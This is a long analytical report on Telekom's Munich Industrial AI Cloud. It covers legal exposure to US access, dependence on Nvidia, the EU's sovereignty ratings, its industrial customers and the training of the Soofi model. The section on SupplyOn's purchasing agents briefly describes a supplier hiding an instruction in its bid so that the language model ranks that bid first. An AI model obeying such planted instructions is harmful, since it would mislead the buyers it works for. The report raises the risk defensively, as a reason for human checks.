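An order from an American court could put Telekom in conflict with European law. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* explained that European data protection authorities may forbid a company to disclose personal data to a foreign authority. The CLOUD Act lets providers object on such grounds only if the foreign country has an agreement with the US, and even then an American judge would decide. Britain and Australia had signed such agreements when the scholars wrote their opinion, but Germany had not.

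### Intelligence services and American suppliers

The CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations. Intelligence services can use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which covers foreigners outside the US. A secret court approves categories of information for up to a year, so the services don't need a warrant for each person.

In 2022 an unnamed cloud data center challenged an order under Section 702, and the secret court agreed that the law didn't cover it. Congress widened the definition in 2024, so the section now clearly includes data centers, but for servers outside the US, coverage again depends on whether an American company controls them. The version the Cologne scholars examined was due to expire on April 20, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

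Executive Order 12333, a presidential order of 1981, allows American intelligence services to collect data abroad without the operator's help. The National Security Agency has confirmed that it exploits weaknesses in telecommunications systems for this purpose. A provider's ownership offers no protection against this, so German and American providers alike have to rely on good security.

Nvidia and other American suppliers are fully subject to American law. Selling a chip does not give them control over the buyer's data, but a permanent remote maintenance account could. If Nvidia's technicians could log in to the Munich machines at any time, an American court might conclude that Nvidia could obtain the data in practice. T-Systems can avoid this by opening access only for a particular repair and watching what the technician does. Telekom and Nvidia have not published their arrangements.

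Encryption gives only limited protection. A provider that stores only encrypted files and has no key cannot hand over readable ones. The Cologne scholars think this arrangement is legally possible but risky for companies under American jurisdiction, because American procedure can require them to preserve evidence. AI also poses a technical problem, because a GPU normally has to work on decrypted data. Encrypted storage therefore doesn't protect a design while the simulation is running.

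T-Systems makes the strongest version of Telekom's case on its website for T Cloud Public, a separate product from the Industrial AI Cloud but with the same operator. It describes itself as a wholly European provider and writes that access by foreign governments, even under the CLOUD Act, "is not possible". This is too absolute, because American courts can sometimes claim jurisdiction over European companies, and intelligence services sometimes obtain data without asking. A fairer claim is that the usual legal route, through an American parent company, does not exist in Munich, which is a real advantage over the American provider in Frankfurt.

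How much this advantage matters depends on the customer. heise online cited three lawyers who think customers can use even Microsoft 365 without breaking European data protection law, because the abstract risk of American access doesn't by itself make a provider unreliable, though other experts disagree. An office chair manufacturer may reasonably accept that risk, but an arms company probably should not.

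### Who operates the system

T-Systems runs the cloud service, Polarise operates the hardware, and Telekom says that only European employees administer the data. This restriction is the strongest part of the sovereignty claim after the legal one, because administrators can copy files, change who may see them, or shut a customer out. "European" does not necessarily mean German, but staff elsewhere in the EU are also outside the direct authority of an American employer.

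An operator is independent only if it can also solve its own problems. T-Systems and Polarise can replace a broken fan or restart a server without outside help. But if an error in Nvidia's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, makes the GPUs give wrong results, only Nvidia can properly correct it. An experienced European engineer could solve many problems that fall between these two cases, but an operator might call Nvidia anyway. Telekom has not disclosed how often it needs Nvidia's help.

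Running a cluster of 10,000 GPUs is useful experience that few German companies have, and the people who gain it in Munich could later run a cluster with another manufacturer's chips.

### Who can withhold the technology

Telekom's claim to digital sovereignty is weakest on technology. The center runs on Nvidia's GPUs, drivers, CUDA-X libraries and AI Enterprise software, and Nvidia is subject to American export rules.

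The US has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has treated Germany as a close ally. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most countries, but not to Germany and 17 other allies and partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of it was to apply. Telekom announced in November 2026 that it would add B300 chips, which suggests the company did not expect export rules to stop the delivery.

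Germany has no right to this favorable treatment. An American administration could require licenses for chip exports to Germany without German consent, and digital sovereignty is supposed to mean not needing American permission. American rules also apply to the chips after delivery, so Telekom would need an American license to sell its used GPUs to a buyer in a restricted country.

If the US government stopped all deliveries and support, the GPUs in Munich would keep running, since they don't need a connection to Nvidia for each job. The installed drivers and routines would still work, and customers would keep their models and data. Nvidia has publicly denied that its GPUs contain a kill switch, although outsiders can't fully check this because the firmware is not open.

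Companies usually license Nvidia's AI Enterprise software by subscription, and there is no public information on what would happen in Munich if Nvidia refused to renew. Customers could still do much of their AI work with the basic driver and open-source programs.

The missing updates would become a problem within months. If a flaw in the driver let one customer read another's memory, T-Systems could not get a fix from Nvidia. It could reduce the danger by giving each customer whole machines, but would lose some flexibility. Developers would also increasingly build new AI models for newer versions of Nvidia's software.

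After that the hardware would slowly wear out. At an assumed failure rate of 5 percent a year, about 8,600 of 10,000 GPUs would be left after three years. Technicians could repair some machines with parts from others. The center would therefore survive a short dispute with Washington quite well but gradually fall behind in a long one. An American provider under the same orders might have to end its service at once.

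Nvidia also depends on foreign suppliers. *Quantum leap in German AI* mentions its need for raw materials from China. Manufacturers in Taiwan produce most of its chips, using lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose most advanced machines no competitor can match. Europe could therefore retaliate if the US cut off supplies. But Telekom has no say in what ASML exports, and such a fight would hurt everyone involved.

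### Chips from Dresden

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced at the Munich event on November 9, 2026 that chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity would also be used in the future, according to the dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. This is meant to further strengthen technological sovereignty.

The report does not give the number of chips, a date or the type of work the chips would do. For scale, 200 chips would be one percent of a center with 20,000 GPUs. The report also attributes the announcement to Wildberger, not Telekom, so it is unclear how firm the commitment is.

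A new chip needs compatible software as well as computing power. Developers have written a lot of AI and simulation software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which does not run on other manufacturers' chips. They would have to adapt each program to the new chip, test it again and make it fast. This is easiest for inference with a few widely used models, so Sparxity would have a better chance there than in training or industrial simulation.

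Sparxity is based in Dresden, but its chips may be made elsewhere, since many chip companies only design their products and have them made in Asia. A small installation in Munich could still be valuable to Sparxity, because a start-up needs a large data center to prove that its chips work reliably. The installation would hardly change Telekom's dependence on Nvidia for several years.

### The European Commission's scale

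In October 2025, the European Commission published a method for measuring how sovereign a cloud is, for use in one of its own tenders. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each cloud service a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 for each objective.

At SEAL-0, companies from outside the EU fully control the service under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, called "data sovereignty", EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends substantially on foreign suppliers. At SEAL-3, foreign companies have only marginal control. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control and no critical foreign dependencies.

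The lowest level in any objective becomes the overall level, so excellent data protection can't make up for a weak supply chain. The Commission also calculates a percentage score, but only to compare services that have reached the required minimum. Supply chain and technology together make up 35 percent of the score. A service with no points in those two areas and full points elsewhere would score 65 percent and could still fail because of its SEAL.

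The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, from June 2026, describes what each level requires. No official rating of the Munich center is public. Applying the guidance to the known facts gives roughly the following picture:

| Objective | Weight | Likely SEAL for Munich | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 2 | German operator, but no Nvidia updates if supplies stopped |
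| Legal | 10% | 2 | No American parent, but exposed to export rules |
| Data and AI | 10% | 2 or 3 | Data stay in Germany; control of encryption keys unclear |
| Operations | 15% | 2 or 3 | European staff; need for Nvidia's help unclear |
| Supply chain | 20% | 2 at most | American chips; right to audit suppliers unclear |
| Technology | 15% | 2 | Some open-source software, but CUDA and the chips are proprietary |
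| Security | 10% | 2 or 3 | Local operation; depends on certificates and audits |
| Environment | 5% | Unclear | Renewable electricity, but few published measurements |

That would make the center SEAL-2 overall if Telekom can provide the missing evidence, for instance that it can audit its critical suppliers. On the strategic side, the guidance describes a SEAL-2 service as one that keeps running after a break with its technology supplier but no longer gets updates or security patches. This would probably happen in Munich after such a break.

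SEAL-3 looks out of reach with current technology because its legal objective allows no exposure of EU member states to export controls. The Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is not a relevant standard today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and it suggests relaxing that level at least temporarily.

Such ratings depend a lot on who does them. An unofficial rating by Abilian, a French software company, gives Open Telekom Cloud, the older name of T Cloud Public, SEAL-2 for law, supply chain and technology, and SEAL-2 overall. A second Abilian entry, for T-Systems, also covers T Cloud Public but gives it SEAL-4 for law, SEAL-3 for supply chain and technology, and SEAL-3 overall. Neither entry covers the Munich center, which depends more on Nvidia than an ordinary cloud does.

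The Commission required only SEAL-2 in its tender. In April 2026 it chose four providers to avoid depending on a single one, according to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). Telekom was not among them. One winner, a group led by the Belgian telecommunications company Proximus, includes S3NS, a joint venture of the French defense company Thales and Google Cloud. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) describes this as a sign that non-European technology can count as sovereign if the rules for operating it are strict enough.

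By that standard, Nvidia's chips would not disqualify Munich. A critic could answer that the standard is low. The Commission had to set a minimum that enough providers could meet, so the standard reflects what the European market offers more than what independence would require.

### Two projects called Deutschland-Stack

Telekom's publicity also links the Munich center with the Deutschland-Stack, a name that refers to two different things. A stack is a layered set of IT components, with computers at the bottom, then operating systems and databases, and applications at the top.

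The government's Deutschland-Stack is a planned set of building blocks with open standards for public administration. It is meant to make government IT independent of foreign providers and to let federal, state and local systems work together. For example, if a town office and a federal agency use the same open format for addresses, they can exchange them without a converter, and each can change its software supplier later.

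Telekom and SAP use the name for their joint commercial offer. SAP's platform and applications run on the Munich center and T Cloud. By the opening, the two companies were selling the offer to industry as well as to the public institutions and security customers Schindera had named in November 2025.

Kühn's announcement calls the Munich center the basis for the "Deutschland stack" that Telekom and SAP provide, but the glossary entry it refers readers to describes the government's initiative. A reader could easily conclude that the government had chosen Telekom and SAP to build its stack, though the announcement contains no evidence of that.

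T Cloud Public provides a more solid connection. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom brings sovereign cloud infrastructure to German public administration* describes a technical framework by GovTech Deutschland that follows the security requirements of the government's stack. Two public-sector platforms, Deutschlandplattform and MEDI:CUS, already run on this framework. A company can reasonably advertise that its product meets the government's requirements, but this connection concerns Telekom's general cloud, and other companies can try to meet the same requirements.

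SAP's part also creates a risk of lock-in that has nothing to do with America. Telekom argued in its September briefing that even a purely German platform would offer little sovereignty if customers could hardly get their data and processes out. SAP is German, but an agency that builds 50 applications on its commercial Business Technology Platform could find them expensive to move. Whether the joint offer serves the purpose of the government's stack therefore depends on how open its interfaces and data formats are.

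### Whether American chips make the claim hollow

In the briefing, Telekom described sovereignty as still having a choice when political, economic or technical conditions change. Critics can use this definition against the company, because Europe has very little choice when it comes to the most important component, the chips. A customer in Munich can choose another operator but will usually find Nvidia chips there too, and the main alternative for demanding AI work, AMD, is also American.

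Hendrik Wüst, the minister-president of North Rhine-Westphalia, warned at Digital X that one-sided technological dependence endangers the state's ability to act. He was not criticizing the Munich center, but its dependence on Nvidia fits that description.

Wildberger took the opposite view when Telekom and Nvidia presented the project in November 2025. He said that Germany could develop its own abilities only through open exchange, "in partnerships at eye level and not by isolating ourselves". The argument is that German companies need powerful chips now to train their own models and sell their own industrial software. A country that waited for a competitive European GPU would stay independent in principle but might have no AI industry left to protect. The Soofi language model, which is being trained on the Munich machines, is an example of what the chips make possible.

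German companies are similarly divided. In a Bitkom survey that Telekom cites, 85 percent considered Germany too dependent on American cloud providers, but 43 percent saw no equivalent European alternative for their needs. Only 37 percent would accept drawbacks such as higher costs or fewer functions for a cloud that runs exclusively in Germany with special protection against foreign access. Telekom targets this market with a model that changes the operator but lets customers keep the technology they know.

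Klingbeil's wording was fairly modest, since he said that the center strengthens digital sovereignty, not that it achieves it. This is correct for a company that would otherwise rent from an American provider, because a European operator has control and US authorities cannot use their usual route to the data under the CLOUD Act. It is not correct for the chips, because the company depends on Nvidia either way. Söder's Fort Knox comparison is also defensible if it refers to the data.

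Wildberger's argument is about the future, so it is harder to test. Operating the center gives German engineers experience, and Sparxity may get to try out its chips there. But every program customers write for CUDA makes it more expensive for them to leave Nvidia. Telekom could limit this by encouraging customers to use software that also runs on other chips, but it has little commercial reason to do so while nearly all its chips come from Nvidia.

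Wildberger's "eye level" description is also doubtful. Telekom is a small customer for Nvidia compared with the builders of the Stargate site in Texas. The EU as a whole would be a much larger customer, but the chips for its planned gigafactories will also come from America, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

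## What industrial customers run in Munich

Telekom named Siemens, Daimler Truck and Agile Robots among the center's users when it announced the center's expansion in November 2026. Bernhard also listed the robotics software company Wandelbots, the simulation company PhysicsX, the legal AI company Noxtua, and Currenta, which runs chemical parks on the Lower Rhine.

T-Systems has quantified the benefit for only one of these companies, Daimler Truck. Little is known about the others beyond the kind of work they do, which varies widely in how many chips it needs and whether those chips have to be in Germany.

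### Simulating physics

Siemens' Simcenter is a family of programs that calculate how a product will behave before anyone builds it. One of them, STAR-CCM+, simulates flows such as the air around a car. It divides the air into millions of small cells and stores the pressure and velocity in each. Then it calculates how much air passes between neighboring cells over a fraction of a second, updates all the values and repeats the calculation. An engineer may need thousands of these steps to determine the drag.

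A GPU can update many cells at once because each cell depends mainly on its neighbors. The work also divides well among several GPUs. If eight of them share 100 million cells, each can take a cube with about 230 cells along every edge. Only a little over 1 percent of its cells touch another GPU's cube, so the GPUs exchange fairly little data.

BMW and Siemens used Blackwell chips to speed up aerodynamic simulations of whole cars by a factor of 30, according to CIMdata, a consultancy for product development software. At that rate, a five-day run would take four hours. These were transient simulations, which follow the eddies behind the car as they change, so they take much longer than simulations of the average flow.

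Exxact's *Siemens GPU Accelerated Solutions* reports a smaller gain. In its benchmark, one workstation card, a generation older than the RTX PRO cards in Munich, solved a flow problem 3.3 times faster than a 96-core server processor. Exxact sells such cards, but the result is plausible. The card is very slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so the program probably does much of its work with lower-precision numbers or spends most of its time waiting for memory. That is good news for Telekom, because the B300 chips it is adding also have hardly any 64-bit capacity.

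It isn't clear when Siemens customers could first run such simulations in Munich. Cedrik Neike, who heads Siemens' industrial software and automation business, told Kühn for the opening announcement that the faster simulations were already a reality, "not a promise for the future". A day later, Abolhassan (2026), in *Germany's first AI factory for manufacturing*, wrote that Simcenter was part of the offer but that T-Systems would add "GPU-powered simulations" in the coming months. He listed Siemens' Digital Twin Composer and its AI assistants among the planned additions.

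### Replacing the simulation with a learned model

Even a fast simulation is too slow for an engineer who wants to compare thousands of designs. PhysicsX and Siemens both offer neural networks that are trained on the results of a few hundred simulations and can then predict the result for a new shape without going through the time steps. Engineers call these surrogate or reduced-order models.

Siemens' version, Simcenter PhysicsAI, is an add-on to STAR-CCM+. ETMM Online's *Siemens introduces new add-on for AI-powered CFD design exploration* reported that it is about 1,000 times as fast as traditional methods. The software uses geometric deep learning, in which the network works directly on the 3D shape, so the engineer does not have to describe each design by a short list of dimensions.

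Suppose an engineer wants to find the most efficient of 10,000 blade designs for a cooling fan, using one DGX machine with eight GPUs. Assume a full simulation of one design takes two hours on one GPU. She simulates 400 designs and trains a neural network on the results, which takes another four hours. The network makes each prediction 1,000 times faster than a full simulation, in 7.2 seconds. The factor of 1,000 is the only published number in this example. She then checks the 40 most promising designs with full simulations.

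| Step | Full simulations only | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating 400 designs for training | – | 100 hours |
| Training the network | – | 4 hours |
| Screening 10,000 designs | 2,500 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Checking the best 40 | – | 10 hours |
| Total | 2,500 hours (104 days) | 116.5 hours (5 days) |

She finishes about 21 times sooner, not 1,000 times, because the training simulations take up most of the five days. If she had only 400 designs to compare, the network would save her no time. For the next fan, she can reuse the network as long as the new designs resemble the old ones, so she needs only 12.5 hours for screening and checking.

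Siemens advertises that engineers can explore hundreds of design variants "in hours instead of weeks". That fits the example if the network is already trained. Simulating 400 designs on a single GPU would take 33 days, while the network would process them in 48 minutes. A manufacturer that has kept its old simulation results can train the network on them and avoid much of the initial work, which is one of the more convincing examples of the value of company data. CIMdata reported that training is also up to ten times faster on several GPUs.

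The engineer's results can be wrong for several reasons, and the first is the training data. STAR-CCM+ approximates turbulence because calculating every small eddy would take far too long. If the simulation overstates the efficiency of a certain type of blade by two percentage points, the network will learn the overstated value. Comparing the network's results with further simulations won't reveal the mistake, so she would have to build a fan and measure its efficiency.

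The network then adds its own error. To estimate it, she can leave 50 of the 400 simulations out of the training and see how well the network predicts them. Suppose its predictions are typically off by half a percentage point. If the errors were random and independent, the largest overestimate in a list of 10,000 designs would be almost two points, so a design could reach the top because its prediction was too high rather than because it was good. The 40 full simulations at the end catch such cases, but they can't recover a good design that the network underrated, because it would not be among the 40.

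The network is least reliable for designs unlike those in its training data. If the steepest blade in that data had an angle of 35 degrees and efficiency rose steadily up to there, the network may predict that efficiency keeps rising at 40 degrees, although the air could separate from the blade and efficiency collapse. A search for the best design tends to lead to designs like this, outside the range of the training data. Siemens includes error metrics in its software, but they are only informative if the test designs resemble the ones the engineer wants to screen.

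Kühn named PhysicsX as one of the first users in Munich, and T-Systems also sells engineering services together with it, mainly to car and aircraft manufacturers. Abolhassan gives virtual wind tunnels and crash tests as examples. If Munich has around 7,200 B200 chips, as the description of its pods suggests, nearly 900 engineers would have to run a project like the one with the fan at the same time to fill the center.

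### Seven days to less than one at Daimler Truck

Abolhassan gave only one concrete result at the press conference in November 2026. According to Bernhard, he said that Daimler Truck now needs less than a day to test new vehicle functions, down from seven days.

Abolhassan did not say what the seven days consisted of, what kind of function Daimler Truck was testing, what computers it had used before or how many GPUs it rents now. It is also unclear whether the figure describes one test or an average, and whether the company changed its software at the same time.

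Without this information, nobody can tell how much the Munich chips contributed. Suppose a driver assistance function has to pass 10,000 simulated traffic situations of one minute each. One computer running them in sequence would need about seven days, while eight identical computers would finish in less than one. The whole gain would then come from using more machines, which Daimler Truck could have rented from any large cloud provider.

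How much the gain helps depends on the rest of the development process. If engineers spend two weeks fixing problems between tests, a full cycle shrinks from 21 days to 15, less than a third. If they change one setting and test again right away, they can try seven versions in the time one used to take. The result is probably real, since Telekom is unlikely to invent a number about such a well-known customer. But it came from the head of the company selling the service, and it is weak evidence of what other manufacturers can expect.

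### Digital twins of factories

A planner builds a digital twin from existing files, such as the drawings of the hall and the 3D models of the robots. These usually come from different companies and programs. Nvidia's Omniverse combines them using OpenUSD, an open file format that stores a 3D scene in layers. The robot supplier can update its robot in one layer while the planner moves a conveyor in another, and neither overwrites the other's work. The software then adds physics, so that parts fall and collide, and connects the machines' control programs.

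EDAG, an engineering company that works mostly for the car industry, offers such twins on a platform called metys. EDAG uses the Omniverse libraries and Isaac Sim, Nvidia's open-source robot simulator. Kühn reported in *Sovereignty for the SMEs* that the platform would run on T Cloud Public, Telekom's general-purpose cloud, and that EDAG would also use the Munich center. This division is sensible because ordinary servers can store a factory model and handle logins, and only the simulation and the 3D images need GPUs.

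EDAG also plans to sell smaller manufacturers ready-made packages that include computing time in Munich, so it is both a customer and a sales channel for Telekom.

The Twin4Trucks project at Daimler Truck's main plant in Wörth gives an idea of what a factory twin achieves in practice. From September 2022 to the end of 2025, the partners tried to connect data from assembly, material supply and quality control. One application monitors screw connections automatically, so workers no longer have to test them by hand. A project member said in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI in Truck Production* that the benefits were hard to quantify and that stronger connections between the data were still missing.

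The project started more than three years before the Munich center opened, so it is not evidence for the center. It does suggest that much of the work on a digital twin is connecting data, which GPUs do little to help with. EDAG blames failed AI projects on fragmented data and incompatible tools, and manufacturers told Bitkom much the same. EDAG sells a remedy for these problems, but the complaint is common enough to be credible.

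### Training robots in simulation

In a simulator, thousands of copies of a robot can practice at the same time, and nobody has to put the parts back after each attempt. If one GPU runs 4,000 copies at normal speed, an assumed but realistic number for a simple task, the robot gathers more than five months of practice in an hour. The program keeps the changes in the robot's behavior that lead to more successful grips and discards the others.

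The simulated world is never quite right, especially for soft things such as cables and rubber seals. A program trained with only one friction value may drop the part when the real surface is oilier. Developers therefore randomly vary the friction, weight, lighting and camera position between copies of the simulation. The program has to handle the whole range, which hopefully includes the real factory, but it may then move more cautiously than a program tuned to one machine.

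Agile Robots wants to train a foundation model, a general model that it can adapt to many robots and tasks. Hacker wrote for Nvidia in *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Industrial AI Cloud* that the company would use the Munich center to generate large datasets, then train and test models for entire fleets of robots. This probably needs more computing power per customer than any other industrial use in Munich. Agile Robots was already using the center when it opened.

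Wandelbots sells software that controls robots from different manufacturers. Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026* (2026) describes the company as a customer that uses the Munich cloud to combine data from several production sites and turn them into training data. Robots can then improve their movements without a programmer adjusting each one. Telekom also says Wandelbots uses the data "in real time". This can't mean that the Munich data center controls the robots directly, because it is too far away to respond fast enough.

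Companies also resist collecting their data in one place. At the same trade fair, members of RoX, a German research project on AI for robots that involves 22 companies, agreed that firms find it extremely difficult to share data because they fear disclosing something sensitive. They recommended that companies exchange data directly. Wandelbots instead has to persuade its customers to trust a central collection, and a German data center may help.

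### AI agents in purchasing

SupplyOn runs a platform on which about 140,000 companies in more than 100 countries handle orders, deliveries and quality checks with their suppliers. In June 2026 it announced that a new product, AI-native Sourcing, would use the Munich center. The product consists of AI agents, which are language models that can carry out several steps on their own and use other programs. WebWire's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe's Supply Chains* lists their tasks as selecting suppliers, evaluating bids and preparing purchasing decisions.

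If a buyer needs 20,000 aluminum housings, the agent could search the platform for foundries with the right certificate and draft a request to ten of them. It could then read the bids, convert the prices to the same currency and quantity, and find that one foundry has left out the cost of the mold. The buyer would get a ranked list with reasons. SupplyOn wants to add agents for planning, quality assurance, invoices and risk management later.

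A misread price could send the order to the wrong foundry, and a supplier could hide an instruction in its bid for the language model to rank that bid first. The buyer should therefore check at least the leading bids, which reduces the time saved.

This work needs few chips. Ten bids of 40 pages come to roughly 280,000 word fragments. A model with 100 billion parameters would process them in about a minute on one B200, assuming a million billion operations per second. If each of the 140,000 companies did this once a week, 13 GPUs would be enough on average. Agents often process the same text several times, and most buyers work during the day, so the real number could be ten or twenty times higher, which would still be a small part of the center.

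Scheer PAS, a German software company, plans something similar for business processes in general. Its platform for coordinating AI agents will use both T Cloud Public and the Munich center, according to Langkamp in *Telekom and Scheer Group Form Partnership in Process Automation*.

### Customers and announced partners

Telekom's announcements mix companies that already use the center with companies that supply software for it or have only expressed interest. Sorting them by the firmest public evidence gives a clearer picture:

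| Company | Work in Munich | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Simulation, industrial software | User and software supplier |
| Daimler Truck | Tests of vehicle functions | User |
| Agile Robots | General model for robots | User since the opening |
| PhysicsX | Engineering models | User since the opening, also sells with T-Systems |
| Wandelbots | Training data for robots | Customer |
| Noxtua | AI for legal work | User |
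| Currenta | Not disclosed | User |
| EDAG | Digital twins, packages for smaller firms | Signed in April 2026 |
| SupplyOn | Purchasing agents | Partnership with a first product |
| Scheer PAS | Process automation | Partnership, use planned |
| Quantum Systems | AI for drones | Partner, listed as a user in June 2026 |
| Perplexity | Answering users' questions | Partner, use unconfirmed |
| Mercedes-Benz, BMW | Simulation through Siemens | Named by Siemens only |
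| Volkswagen | None announced | Customer of another Telekom cloud |

Calling a company a "user" implies some kind of contract, but Telekom has not disclosed how many GPUs any of these companies rents or for how long.

In November 2025 Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said that customers "like Mercedes-Benz and the BMW Group" could run simulations at the center, Schindera reported. Hacker then described this possibility as a plan, writing that the two carmakers "will use" the center, although he attributed this to Siemens. Neither appears among the users Bernhard listed a year later.

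Volkswagen signed a large contract with T-Systems for T Cloud Private, which T-Systems runs at Volkswagen's own sites. According to Deutsche Telekom, Abolhassan promised that this would give the carmaker "easy access" to the AI center in Munich, but the promise does not show that Volkswagen has placed an order there.

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said in November 2025 that he was pleased to partner on the project, and T-Systems still counted the company as part of its "ecosystem" at the opening. Perplexity does not appear in the lists of users that Telekom published in June and November 2026. The lists may be incomplete, but Perplexity probably never moved a significant part of its work to Munich.

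Quantum Systems was also cautious at first. Its co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, said that the center "can play a vital role" in training AI models securely, but he did not commit the company to anything. By June 2026, Telekom listed Quantum Systems among the companies already using the platform and wrote that the company was developing and operating autonomous systems. The list also included Noxtua, whose legal AI is meant to analyze more than 60 million documents.

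### Which jobs need a German cloud

Customers choose Munich for these jobs because of their data and who might want to see it. None of the jobs needs to run in Germany for technical reasons. A simulation gives the same result on a B200 in Munich, Frankfurt or Texas, and an extra tenth of a second's delay makes no difference to the engineer. Siemens sells STAR-CCM+ through a general cloud service, Simcenter X, which customers can open in a browser and pay for with credits (SemiWiki, 2025).

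Quantum Systems has the strongest reason to use a German provider. It makes drones for armed forces and other customers, and its flight data or target-recognition models could be useful to a foreign government. Military customers may also prohibit their suppliers from using a foreign provider. Noxtua has the next strongest reason, because lawyers have a legal duty to keep their clients' affairs secret. A law firm may be allowed to use an American provider under certain conditions, but a German one is easier to justify.

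T-Systems is looking for more customers of this kind. According to Converge Digest, it has started selling software by the American company ServiceNow from its own German cloud, for regulated sectors with strict data sovereignty requirements.

SupplyOn and the manufacturers handle trade secrets. Bids contain prices that competitors want to know, and a simulation of an unreleased truck can reveal its design. No general law forbids companies to process such secrets on an American provider's computers, and many do.

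Some work could go to the cheapest provider. Training robots in simulated scenes, for example, involves few secrets apart from the robot's design and the finished program. A manufacturer can also split its work, for instance by training a general model abroad and refining it with its own production data in Munich.

### Advice for smaller firms, and the harder-to-sell cards

Abolhassan admitted in November 2026 that smaller firms need help before they can use the center, because it isn't easy to build an industrial application from a foundation model. Bernhard reported that T-Systems has 40 models ready in Munich and wants to be able to take such customers "by the hand". A machine shop with 80 employees would first have to find out which of the 40 suits its problem, then collect and clean its data, and finally connect the result to its machines. Advice on these steps could easily cost the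 shop more than its use of the GPUs.

This also affects Telekom's profit. Advising a hundred small firms takes many specialists, while one company training a large model can use hundreds of chips under a single contract. Packages such as EDAG's could solve part of the problem, because EDAG would advise the firms and Telekom would only supply the computing time.

Customers mainly want the B200s, and Abolhassan said the RTX cards are harder to sell and need more explanation. By May 2026 the B200s had sold out, while RTX utilization had reached only about 40 percent, according to MarketBeat's account of Telekom's earnings call.

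One likely reason is that companies training large models already know they need B200s. The RTX PRO cards are best for digital twins, 3D images and smaller simulations, where the customer often has to prepare a lot of data first. A company can also put a similar card in an engineer's workstation, which may be cheaper than renting if the engineer uses it every day.

The cards that sold slowly are thus the ones best suited to the virtual factories in Telekom's publicity. Industrial customers may still have used the cloud, since Siemens' simulations and Agile Robots' training can also run on B200s. But in the first months, demand for virtual factories was clearly weaker than demand for chips that train large models.

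## Training the Soofi language model

Soofi, short for Sovereign Open-Source Foundation Models, is a publicly funded German project to develop open language models. It is the best-documented customer of the Munich cloud because its researchers published how many GPUs they used and for how long.

Seven research institutions and two start-ups, ellamind and Merantix Momentum, work on Soofi. The research institutions are two Fraunhofer institutes (IAIS and IIS), DFKI, the universities of Würzburg and Hannover, TU Darmstadt and the Berliner Hochschule für Technik. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) coordinates the project. Its launch announcement, *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* (2025), refers to six research institutions but lists all seven, perhaps because two belong to Fraunhofer.

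The economics ministry promised €20 million in funding through the end of July 2026. The partners wanted to build an open model with 100 billion parameters, derive a reasoning model from it, and try out some initial AI agents. KI Bundesverband argued that no European model was large enough for companies to adapt to their own industry or use to train smaller models. That was debatable, since the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, already existed.

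Leibniz University Hannover awarded Telekom the computing contract. T-Systems (2025) announced the award on November 20, while the Munich center was still under construction. Jörg Bienert of KI Bundesverband told Kühn that Telekom had won an international tender because of its modern infrastructure and excellent service.

The contract was "worth tens of millions," according to Langkamp in *European sovereignty*. The phrase is probably a translation of a German expression for €10 million or more, in which case the computing would take at least half of the grant. Taken literally, it would mean the computing used up the whole grant. Under the contract, Telekom reserved around 130 DGX B200 machines with more than 1,000 GPUs, about a tenth of the center, exclusively for Soofi from March 2026.

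### A smaller model than planned

The consortium announced its first model, Soofi S, on June 17, 2026, according to the University of Würzburg's *Soofi S* (2026). The model has 31.6 billion parameters, less than a third of the original goal, and uses only 3.2 billion of them for each word fragment. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe its design and training in detail in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

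Soofi S is a "mixture of experts," which means that each fragment passes through only some of its parameters, whereas in an ordinary, or dense, model it passes through all of them. Soofi S has 23 layers that each contain 128 small networks, the experts. A router in each layer picks six of them for each fragment, and two more experts process every fragment. The other experts have to stay in memory because the router may pick them for the next fragment. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up 63 gigabytes, so it fits on a single B200 or even one RTX PRO card.

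Another 23 layers use a method called Mamba-2. Most language models rely on attention layers, which compare each new fragment with stored results for all earlier ones, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. A Mamba layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each fragment. Soofi S has only six attention layers and stores about 6 kilobytes per fragment.

This makes the model fast with long documents. In a test with 32 simultaneous texts of 40,000 fragments each, one B200 running the model generated 4,820 fragments per second, 9.2 times as many as when it ran Ministral 3 14B, a dense model from the French company Mistral.

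Droste and colleagues adopted this design unchanged from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, partly because common software could already run it efficiently. They trained the parameters from scratch.

Soofi also has preview versions for following instructions and for step-by-step reasoning, but in the summer of 2026 it had not yet delivered most of the openness it promised. On its model card, Soofi calls the base model a closed beta and "not an open release." Fraunhofer's *Soofi* gives September 2026 as the planned release date. It isn't clear whether the consortium met it. *AI made in Germany* (2026), published on September 7 by deutschland.de, states that any company can download the model, which was at best premature.

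### How much computing the training took

At about six operations per parameter for each fragment, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments would need

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

A thousand B200s that each sustained 0.9 petaFLOPS, 40 percent of their theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision, would finish in about 77 days.

In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. Soofi S processed 26.68 trillion fragments, so it needed about

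6 × 3.2 × 10^9 × 26.68 × 10^12 = 5.1 × 10^23 operations.

That is about a twelfth of the first figure, although Soofi S was trained on more than two and a half times as much text. Training would have taken ten times as many operations if the model had used all its parameters for every fragment.

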